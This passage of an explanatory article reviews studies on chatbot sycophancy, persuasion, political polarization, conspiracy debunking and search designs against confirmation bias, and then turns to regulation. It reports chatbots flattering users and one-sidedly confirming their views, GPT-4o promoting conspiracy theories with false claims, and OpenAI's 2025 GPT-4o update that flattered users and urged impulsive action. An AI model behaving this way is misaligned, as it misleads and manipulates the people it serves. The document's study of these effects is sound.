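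A chatbot can pull people away from their starting view even when most of the information it gives supports that view. Suppose it gives a woman ten arguments about a decision, six for the option she prefers and four against it. If she had already thought of five of the six but only one of the four, she learns one new reason for her choice and three new reasons against it.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a political experiment that fits this account. More than 2,300 Americans talked to chatbots campaigning for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Talking to a chatbot that backed their own candidate had little effect, while Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale. Committed supporters also had little room to become more supportive, which may explain part of the difference.

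Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices best, and flattering language predicted it worst. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme only when the chatbots supplied facts.

Chatbots may also pull people toward the middle by suggesting compromises. In one published transcript, a person leaning toward savings said that a 15% fall in the stock fund would bother them. The chatbot agreed that savings suited them, then suggested an 80/20 split, and they put $200 in the stock fund. In another, a person was inclined to put little of their $3 into a fund shared with two strangers. The chatbot correctly explained that they would get back only 40 cents for each dollar they contributed, but it also suggested a moderate contribution, and they gave $1.61. Habitually recommending the middle option would bring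 people's choices together even if they learned nothing, so it could explain some of the convergence on tasks without a correct answer.

People also became 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had made the right choice. Conlon and Schwardmann treat this as a sign that the chat informed people. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further while reducing errors less, so greater certainty is only weak evidence that people learned something.

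### Were these chatbots typical?

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and most did not expect its result. While 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart. Only 10% predicted depolarization at least as large as the experiment found.

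The experiment's ordinary chatbot had a typical level of sycophancy for its time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the modified one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

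This comparison covers only the first reply to a short message, from models with no memory of the user. Stored profiles and long arguments can both make a chatbot more agreeable, so a chatbot that someone has used for months may be closer to the point where it polarizes choices than these replies suggest.

User demand could also lead companies to make chatbots more sycophantic, but the experiment offers little evidence of such demand. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference of borderline significance. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if users wanted more flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants did prefer approving replies, but the alternative was disapproval. People may want a chatbot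 to be supportive without wanting it to agree with everything they say.

People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, so heavy users do not seem especially vulnerable. People also did not ask for a chat more often on the tasks where it polarized them. They wanted a chat less for moral decisions than for other kinds. If they behave the same way in their own quarrels, this may limit how often they get the kind of approval that Cheng and colleagues studied.

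### Does the same happen with political views?

Few of the 30 tasks involved political identity. The closest was about a policy of accepting inflation in exchange for higher incomes, and no party has that exact tradeoff in its platform. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves people's identity or self-image.

Their control group also had no tool, so the experiment does not show whether chatbots depolarize people more than search engines do. A page of links might have narrowed the gap by either less or more than 0.22 standard deviations. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study, people who searched Google also ended up with views closer together, though partly because of regression to the mean.

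*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared ordinary chatbots with deliberative polls on policy questions. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. About half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, voting, climate and energy.

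The chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. But the spread of opinions grew by 0.11 standard deviation points on the political questions and 0.10 on the questions about chatbots, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the polls. The growth was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not measurably change after the chats (+0.03).

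A wider spread does not by itself contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, because supporters and opponents can move closer while opinions overall become more scattered. Suppose opinions start with a standard deviation of 3 points. Everyone moves 10% of the way toward the average, and also shifts by an individual amount that has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is unrelated to their starting view. The new spread is:

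√[(0.9 × 3)² + 1.5²] ≈ 3.09

The two sides are now 10% closer on average, yet the spread has grown by 0.09.

The unchanged gap between the parties is stronger evidence against a general depolarizing effect. It fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that an ordinary chatbot did not significantly change how extreme people's political attitudes were. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since participants in a deliberative poll meet people who really disagree with them. Their study did not test this explanation.

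Chatbots may affect how firmly people hold political views more than which side they take. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen or weaken participants' views on topics like housing and immigration. The political conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that the chatbot could raise it. But in a study by Rathje and colleagues, a chatbot that agreed with people did make them more certain, so the evidence conflicts on whether chatbots can strengthen political views even when instructed to.

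Hostility between parties can also fall while opinions stay the same. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that AI conversations that went against partisans' expectations reduced this hostility and how far apart people thought the parties were, but did not make opinions on the issues more moderate. People may be reluctant to have such conversations, because they conflicted with what users wanted from a chat.

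### Can a chatbot change beliefs that people want to keep?

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as feeling in control or unusual. If that is the main explanation, facts should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory using the reasons they had given. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

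In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21% in the debunking group and 1% in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points on a 100-point scale (d = 1.15). More than a quarter of the debunking group dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was still there two months later. A second experiment produced a difference of 12.3 points (d = 0.79).

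The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Motivated reasoning could explain that, but these people may also have known more evidence for the theory, which would give a chatbot more to refute. Belief still fell in this group, so wanting to keep a belief did not prevent counterevidence from weakening it.

These dialogues alone are a poor guide to everyday use because an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to change a user's mind. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) therefore removed possible causes of the effect one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when they told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. It shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without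 facts and arguments. Most versions had about 130 participants, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a modest reduction. Even the chatbot told to inform people had to supply facts against their theory, whereas an ordinary chatbot isn't told how much to contradict the user.

A single message that answered the person's own reasons also worked, without any conversation. A good web page could in principle do the same, but the believer would have to find it, and her search terms might lead her to more evidence for the theory. Conversation does seem to help in some settings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots told to argue for a political position were 41 to 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message.

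Other researchers have tried the debunking dialogues on more heated subjects. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that the dialogues work on prejudice with a very long history. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue was somewhat more effective for people who had believed the theory more strongly. In the Trump experiment, the strength of people's initial belief made no significant difference.

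### Eight weeks of everyday use

Researchers prompted all these conversations by asking people to talk about a particular subject. In ordinary life, people use chatbots mostly for other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

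Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from persuasive chatbots, which can't force anyone to discuss policy.

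The same caution applies to the moderating effects in short experiments, since a chatbot that moderates people's views on tax when they discuss tax will do little for those who only ask it for recipes. But the eight-week experiment tested persuasion against users' views, so it can't show whether the effect of agreeing with them builds up over time. Someone looking for support for a belief will raise the subject herself, possibly every day, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for it to come up. The comparison group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot affects people's opinions.

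### Do chatbots nudge everyone toward the centre?

In March 2026 the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported in the Financial Times (*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*) that the leading chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate views closer to those of experts. Grok nudged people toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left. He wrote that hardliners on both sides became more moderate on average even when the chatbots knew their politics.

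No human users took part. According to UnHerd, which published a critical response, Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them political beliefs based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

With this formula, any chatbot that is more moderate than its users will make them more moderate. If two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot answers 50 to both, they move to 18 and 82, and the gap between them shrinks from 80 to 64. If the chatbot flatters them a little by answering 30 to the first and 70 to the second, they move to 14 and 86, and the gap still shrinks, to 72. The gap would widen only if the chatbot's answers were more extreme than the users' opinions.

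UnHerd objects that the 20% weight has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, apparently the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which researchers told the chatbots to persuade people. Other evidence supports this objection. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model moved people when researchers told it to argue for a side, but did not measurably move them toward its own position when it only informed them. Hewitt and colleagues did find shifts after ordinary discussions, though modest compared with those from chatbots told to persuade.

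The magazine's complaint that Burn-Murdoch completely ignored sycophancy seems unfair, since he compared chatbots that knew a user's politics with ones that didn't. His data are useful evidence about what chatbots say to people with strong views, but they don't show how far real people would move, or whether someone who dislikes a moderate answer would accept it, argue with it or stop reading.

### Moderate is not the same as accurate

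Moving toward the centre makes a person more accurate only if the truth lies in that direction. Suppose one person is 90% sure that vaccines cause autism and another puts the chance at 2%. A chatbot that brought both to 50% would remove their disagreement but leave the second person badly misinformed. The chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's analysis almost never endorsed the vaccine claim or the claim that elections were rigged, so on such questions they seem to follow the evidence and not just the middle position.

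Some of the experiments did measure accuracy, including Conlon and Schwardmann's, which used tasks with a correct answer. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled chatbot claims as true. About 1% of participants, roughly 26 people, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the group is too small to show that talking to the chatbot reliably leaves true beliefs intact.

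The chatbot's facts were accurate in those experiments, but false ones can be just as persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Another AI system checked the chatbot's claims. The table gives changes in belief on a 100-point scale.

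| Chatbot | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, but the first two chatbots raised belief in them about as much as they lowered it. People rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. Arguments against a theory did produce large shifts more often in the first experiment, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points after hearing them, compared with 7% after arguments for their theory.

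Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the increase in conspiracy belief by roughly two-thirds but had little effect on debunking. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Whether these conversations made people's beliefs more accurate therefore depended heavily on which claims the chatbot would make.

People who had heard the false claims then had a second conversation, in which a chatbot corrected them. With ordinary GPT-4o, the correction lowered average belief to about three points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

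## Which design changes reduce one-sided searching and answering?

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, so small changes to a chatbot can matter. Designers can also try to change the question a person asks or how much weight they give the answer. Many of the remedies researchers have tested date from the search era, and some depend on features chatbots lack.

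### Changing the question

Having people search a second time is unlikely to help much. Someone whose first page covers only the dangers of caffeine could notice this and look up the benefits, which should loosen the link between their beliefs before and after searching. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people rate their beliefs about caffeine, search with terms of their own, and then rate their beliefs again. Half of them searched twice before the second rating. The two ratings correlated at 0.73 for people who searched twice and 0.58 for people who searched once. The difference could be chance, but a large benefit would probably have made the correlation lower for people who searched twice. Longer conversations with a chatbot may not help either, since users' questions to ChatGPT became slightly less varied as a conversation went on.

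Asking people to imagine the opposite search worked better. Leung and Urminsky told 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before rating their beliefs, half of them considered how those beliefs might have differed if they had used the other search term. The rest got this question only after the rating. Among those asked afterwards, people who searched for benefits were 1.67 points more favourable to caffeine than people who searched for risks. Among those asked beforehand, the gap was 0.87 points.

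The researchers chose the search term, so these participants had no attachment to it. The reminder may have less effect on someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" to win an argument. The question also implies that the results will be one-sided, so some participants may have moderated their ratings without changing their minds.

### Changing the answer

A search engine or chatbot can broaden its answers without asking the user to do anything. To test this, Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that displayed Google's results and a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. Participants wrote their own queries and, without knowing it, got either the usual answer or a broader one. The broader search pages combined results from both sides, or alternated results for the participant's own term with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Leung and Urminsky instructed the ordinary chatbot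 to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the broader one to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. They limited both chatbots to about 250 words.

| Tool and topic | Participants | Average belief after ordinary answer | Average belief after broader answer | Difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, age and thinking ability | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Search engine, caffeine and health | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
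| Chatbot, age and mental ability | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

The last column is calculated from the published t values, and higher belief scores mean a more favourable view of older people's abilities or of caffeine. Broader answers had about the same effect in the chatbot as in the search engine. Participants rated them no less useful or relevant than ordinary answers, but each person saw only one version, so we don't know which they would have preferred side by side.

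In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% expressed interest in a "Search Broadly" button, but those most attached to a belief may be the least likely to use it.

Leung and Urminsky say that broader answers promote belief updating, but these three experiments show only that average beliefs rose. If a broader answer raised everyone's opinion of older people's abilities by 0.58 points, optimists and pessimists would stay just as far apart, and the polarization measure D would be zero. Their earlier caffeine study, which measured beliefs before and after the search, is better evidence that breadth weakens the influence of prior beliefs, though only modestly.

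### When a broader answer is worse

Broader results are less useful when a question has a single short answer. Leung and Urminsky give the example of someone looking up the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, who gains nothing from learning its height. Misinformation is a more serious problem. Broader results on where Barack Obama was born could expose some people to false claims they would not otherwise have seen. They could also dilute those claims for people whose search terms returned little else.

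The harm from broadening a query depends on how the tool does it. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searches that included "engineered famine" often returned unreliable sites, while searches with "famine" alone never did. Removing "engineered" would have protected users from those sites, but adding results for and against an engineered famine might have given a false story half of the results page.

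False balance means presenting two sides as equal when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose 95 of 100 sound studies find that a food additive is harmless, and five find that it causes harm. A page of ten results that alternates between the two sides will show five studies of each kind. A reader who takes the page for a fair sample will conclude that half the research found harm, when only 5% did. Ten studies drawn at random would usually include at most one that found harm.

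A chatbot can convey the balance of evidence more easily than a list of links can. It can say, for example, that 95 of 100 studies agree and then explain what the other five found. But it has to get the proportion right, and an instruction to cover pros and cons doesn't require that. On a question of values, such as whether abortion should be legal, there is no such proportion to match, so giving each side equal space is easier to defend.

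### Labelling and hiding agreeable results

Another approach leaves the results as they are and discourages people from opening the ones they agree with. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) adapted it from social networks, which use warnings and hidden posts against misinformation. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, they gave people with firm views on subjects such as school uniforms a page of 12 results, half on each side. On some pages, a warning about confirmation bias covered four results that supported the participant's view. To uncover one, the participant had to click a button confirming that they were aware of the risk.

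In the first experiment, with 282 people, 34% of clicks on these pages went to agreeing results, compared with 58% on an ordinary page. But people may have skipped the hidden results because uncovering them took an extra click, and not because of anything in the warning. A second experiment, with 307 people, therefore included pages that displayed the warning without hiding the result:

| Page | Clicks that went to agreeing results |
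|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 53% |
| Warning on agreeing results | 41% |
| Warning on agreeing results, which were also hidden | 34% |
| Warning on random results, which were also hidden | 56% |

Rieger and colleagues conclude that warnings alone encourage people to choose fewer agreeing results, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for hiding results. The 12-point drop has a standard error of about 5 points, estimated from the published standard errors. It would pass an ordinary significance test, but probably not one that corrects for comparing five kinds of page.

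Hiding worked partly because people avoided whatever was hidden. On pages with warnings, 12% of clicks went to labelled results when the page hid them and 24% when it did not. Of the people with hidden results, 56% never uncovered any. An engine that hid results it shouldn't could steer people just as effectively, so Rieger and colleagues warn that hiding may manipulate users instead of guiding them.

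They also looked at who ignored the warnings, using three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a toothbrush and toothpaste cost $2.50 together, and the toothbrush costs $2.00 more than the toothpaste. Many people answer that the toothpaste costs 50 cents, but it costs 25. Among people who solved at most one puzzle, 68% never uncovered a result, compared with 47% of those who solved more. People who tend to go with their first thought may thus be more likely to accept the page's default. But the difference in how many results each group uncovered missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.014).

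None of this measurably affected attitudes. On a seven-point scale, people who opened no results moved an average of 1.01 points toward the other side, and people who opened at least one moved 0.84 points. Everyone started with a firm view, so much of this shift may be regression to the mean. In the mock-debate experiment by Rieger and colleagues, too, the order of the results changed people's clicks far more than their beliefs.

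### Showing people what they have been reading

A tool can also give people feedback on their habits. Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, built a browser extension that showed a tightrope walker. As a user's news reading leaned further to one side, the walker came closer to falling. Users with unbalanced reading also got suggestions for sites in the centre or on the other side. A control group installed the same extension but got no feedback for the first 28 days.

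Left-leaning readers who received feedback read slightly more balanced news than those in the control group, by about 0.2 standard deviations. For a typical left-leaning reader, who visited news sites 187 times in four weeks, the effect was equivalent to about four extra visits to a strongly conservative site, or 20 to a neutral one. Most people barely changed, but a few changed a lot. Only about 40 participants had right-leaning reading habits, too few to tell whether feedback affected them.

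The users had all sought out a tool for balancing their reading, and most were liberal men. Even people who want such a tool may not use it much. An earlier version worked only on the link-sharing sites Digg and Reddit, and of the 178 people who installed it, just six read enough news to complete the experiment. Similarly, many of the 84% who liked the idea of a "Search Broadly" button might seldom press it.

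Liao (2016), in *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions*, studied labels that showed each commenter's position or expertise on a prototype discussion site, and recommended fitting designs to the person and the situation. People do differ in how much disagreement they want to read, but a designer would have to identify in advance whom a label or feedback would help. Munson and colleagues tested whether age, gender, ideology, personality or other traits predicted who would respond to their browser extension's feedback, and found none that did.

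Munson and colleagues measured what people read, not what they believed. They caution that balanced news can sometimes leave people more polarized, citing the 1979 death-penalty study. Later research has made that outcome look less likely, but more balanced reading could still leave opinions unchanged, as in Rieger and colleagues' experiments.

### Chatbots that argue back

Unlike a page of links, a chatbot can answer the user's own reasons. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat with a chatbot that opposed their most polarized view on a topic such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged different views and asked questions. A control group had a nonpolitical chat.

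People who got counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the control group. The more receptive chatbot also made them feel warmer toward people who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their knowledge, and more willing to talk to opponents again.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* separates the effect of a chatbot's disagreement from the effect of its party. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to support either the participant's party or the other one, and to either agree or disagree with the participant's position. The table compares a chatbot that shared the participant's party and position with the other three combinations. The first column concerns how much warmer people felt toward their own party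 than toward the other. Before the chat, this gap averaged 47.5 points.

| Chatbot | Change in warmth gap (points) | Change in satisfaction (five-point scale) | Change in willingness to have more such discussions (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

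The other-party chatbot that agreed with people narrowed the gap most, mainly by making them feel warmer toward that party. The own-party chatbot that disagreed with people narrowed it by making them feel colder toward their own side, which is a less attractive way to reduce hostility. The third chatbot's effect disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified its position.

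At least four weeks later, most of the effects had gone, except that people who had talked to the disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

None of these chatbots moderated people's own positions on the issue, which seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's result, but the comparisons differ. Hruschka and Appel compared a chatbot that opposed people's views with a nonpolitical chat, and they chose people's most polarized views, which had the most room to soften. The party labels may also have drawn attention to who held a view rather than the reasons for it. Neither experiment examined how people looked for information afterwards. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's study, a chatbot that took the other side did not lead people to ask significantly broader questions.

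In the party experiment, people were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, so if a company let users choose, most would probably pick a chatbot that agreed with them.

### Making a chatbot less agreeable

The aim of reducing sycophancy is to give people with opposite views the same answer to the same factual question. A chatbot that disagrees with everyone is no better a source of evidence than one that agrees with everyone, because both base their answers on the user's opinion instead of the facts.

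Training is one place to intervene. In the earlier calculation, raters who preferred the agreeable answer 55 times in 100 produced a chatbot that gave it 88% of the time. If better instructions brought the raters' preference down to 51 in 100, the same method would give:

odds = exp(ln(0.51 / 0.49) / 0.1) ≈ 1.5

The chatbot would then give the agreeable answer about 60% of the time. Because training magnifies raters' preferences, a small correction to their ratings can help a lot. Developers could instead double the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, which would reduce the rate from 88% to 73% but also limit the improvements they want from training. Both figures are idealized, and neither measures what users would come to believe.

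Prompts are easier to change than training, and researchers can test them directly on users. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people lost confidence in their views more often with a chatbot told to put accuracy before agreement than with the default version. Leung and Urminsky made a chatbot give broader answers by changing only its prompt, which they say may be easier to introduce widely than a new search algorithm. But the same prompt can affect models differently. In Xiao and Yu's tests, an instruction to look for opposing evidence made several search-equipped models more accurate and one less accurate. A company would have to repeat such tests whenever it changed the model.

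Prompting a chatbot to drop praise such as "great question" would probably achieve little if its evidence stayed one-sided, because the facts, rather than the praise, made political views more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

### Warning people about the chatbot

A warning is meant to change how much weight people give an answer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident while presenting only one side, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 and discussed housing in the first experiment, and ran on Grok 4.5 and covered 15 political questions in the second.

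Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%). In raw points, people without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings cut that by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two figures differ because the 48% is an average of percentages across topics on which the chatbot's success varied widely. It seems safer to say that the warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the effect.

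In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no measurable difference. The notice hardly changed people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be chance.

However, the chatbot argued against everyone who started with a clear view, so the warning helped people keep the opinion they already had. This helps protect them from manipulation, but it could also worsen motivated reasoning by giving people who want to hold on to a belief an excuse to dismiss arguments against it. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

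The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues placed above a sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on people's belief that they had been right in a quarrel. The two studies differ in wording and subject, so the comparison is loose. But this pattern is what we would expect if people discount a chatbot more readily when it disagrees with them than when it agrees. Researchers could test that explanation by showing people the same notice on the same topic and randomly assigning whether the chatbot agrees with them.

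### What carries over from search to chat?

Broader answers have the best evidence in chat of any search-era remedy, because Leung and Urminsky tested them on both search engines and chatbots, with similar results. But each participant in their chatbot experiment got only one answer. In a real conversation, the user can reply to a balanced answer with "tell me more about the risks". A chatbot that broadens every follow-up answer too will frustrate people with good reason to focus on one side, such as a patient who has already decided to stop drinking coffee and wants to know what withdrawal is like.

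Before answering, a chatbot could easily show users the reminder to imagine the opposite question, but so far the evidence for it comes only from search. People ask chatbots about emails and recipes far more often than about disputed facts, so the chatbot would have to recognize one-sided questions and show the reminder only for those. Otherwise, users would soon learn to ignore it.

Hiding search results does not transfer well to chatbots, because it requires separate items, each with a known stance, and a chatbot mixes its evidence together in a few paragraphs. A company could collapse the part of an answer that agrees with the user, but the Delft experiments suggest that many people would never open it, so they might miss the stronger evidence.

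To label or hide results that agree with the user, a tool also needs information about the user's beliefs. Rieger and colleagues got it by asking their participants. A chatbot with a memory may already have it, and could use it to point out the strongest evidence against the user's view. But that would require the same kind of stored profile that increased sycophancy in Jain, Park and colleagues' tests. A broader answer avoids this problem because the tool can give it to every user, whatever they believe.

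Munson and colleagues distinguish feedback that people get before they choose what to read, while they read it, and afterwards. They expect feedback before the choice to change behaviour most, since people can still act on it. Search engine users can get this feedback while they decide which results to open. In a chat, the answer is already written when the user sees it, so feedback beforehand can only influence how the user words the question. Feedback afterwards might work better in chat than it did for news, because a chatbot's history contains people's full questions and not just the names of the sites they visited. A monthly summary could show a user that she had asked about the dangers of nuclear power 14 times and its benefits once.

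## What can companies and regulators do?

Users will get broader answers, or a summary of their own one-sided questions, only if the companies that run chatbots build these features. Those companies also determine how agreeable a chatbot is, and OpenAI has described in detail how it once got this wrong. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

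### How the update got through

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable answer 0.1 lower than an equally good critical one, while users' ratings score it 0.2 higher. With the same penalty as in the earlier calculation (β = 0.1), training on the main signal alone would produce the agreeable answer 27% of the time. If users' ratings then make up 40% of the reward, the agreeable answer comes out ahead:

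0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02

The chatbot would now give it 55% of the time, although the main signal still counts for more than the ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. User ratings are a poor way to detect flattery, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

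OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users like the model. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, so any improvement at OpenAI has not shown up across the industry.

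### What the developers' rules cover

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out. The 2025 version also says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If models always followed that rule, one-sided questions would do much less harm. Developers can't be following a common standard on questions of value, because the six systems in Timoneda's tests behaved so differently on abortion.

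OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test checks, among other things, whether a reply escalates the slant in the user's question. Anthropic's test gives a model the same kind of request from the left and from the right, then compares how well it helps each side and checks whether it acknowledges opposing views.

A chatbot can treat both sides equally and still increase their disagreement if it writes each side an equally strong case for what that side already believes. Checking answers for opposing views addresses part of this problem, but a chatbot could pass by including only the brief "however" that Urminsky describes.

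### Which laws apply?

Regulators have mostly turned to laws written for other products. None of the laws in this table mentions sycophancy.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, rules for very large search engines | OpenAI, at least for ChatGPT's search function | Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data |
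| California's companion chatbot law | Companies that run companion chatbots | Have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, regularly remind known minors that they are talking to AI |
| Maryland's law on children's online services | Companies whose online services fall under it | Do not encourage children to act against their own interests, assess the service's impact |
| Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code | Businesses that offer online products or services | Meet a duty of care to children |
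| General consumer and product law in many US states | Companies that sell to the public | Warn of risks, do not market defective products, do not act unfairly or deceptively |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the compliance deadline as January 2027. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

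It is less clear whether these duties cover ordinary chat. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold, but ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging, which suggests that it could leave out chat too. However, companies must also assess systems related to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat may be one.

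If the woman worried about a reactor asks ChatGPT about nuclear safety, the Act covers an answer based on a web search but may not cover one based on what ChatGPT learned in training. The two answers could read much the same.

The Act is more relevant to motivated reasoning than most laws because it requires OpenAI to assess risks that include harm to civic debate, elections and public health. A chatbot that adapts its answers to users' politics could plausibly pose such a risk. But OpenAI makes the first assessment itself, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for how much people's opinions must shift before the risk counts.

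### The attorneys general

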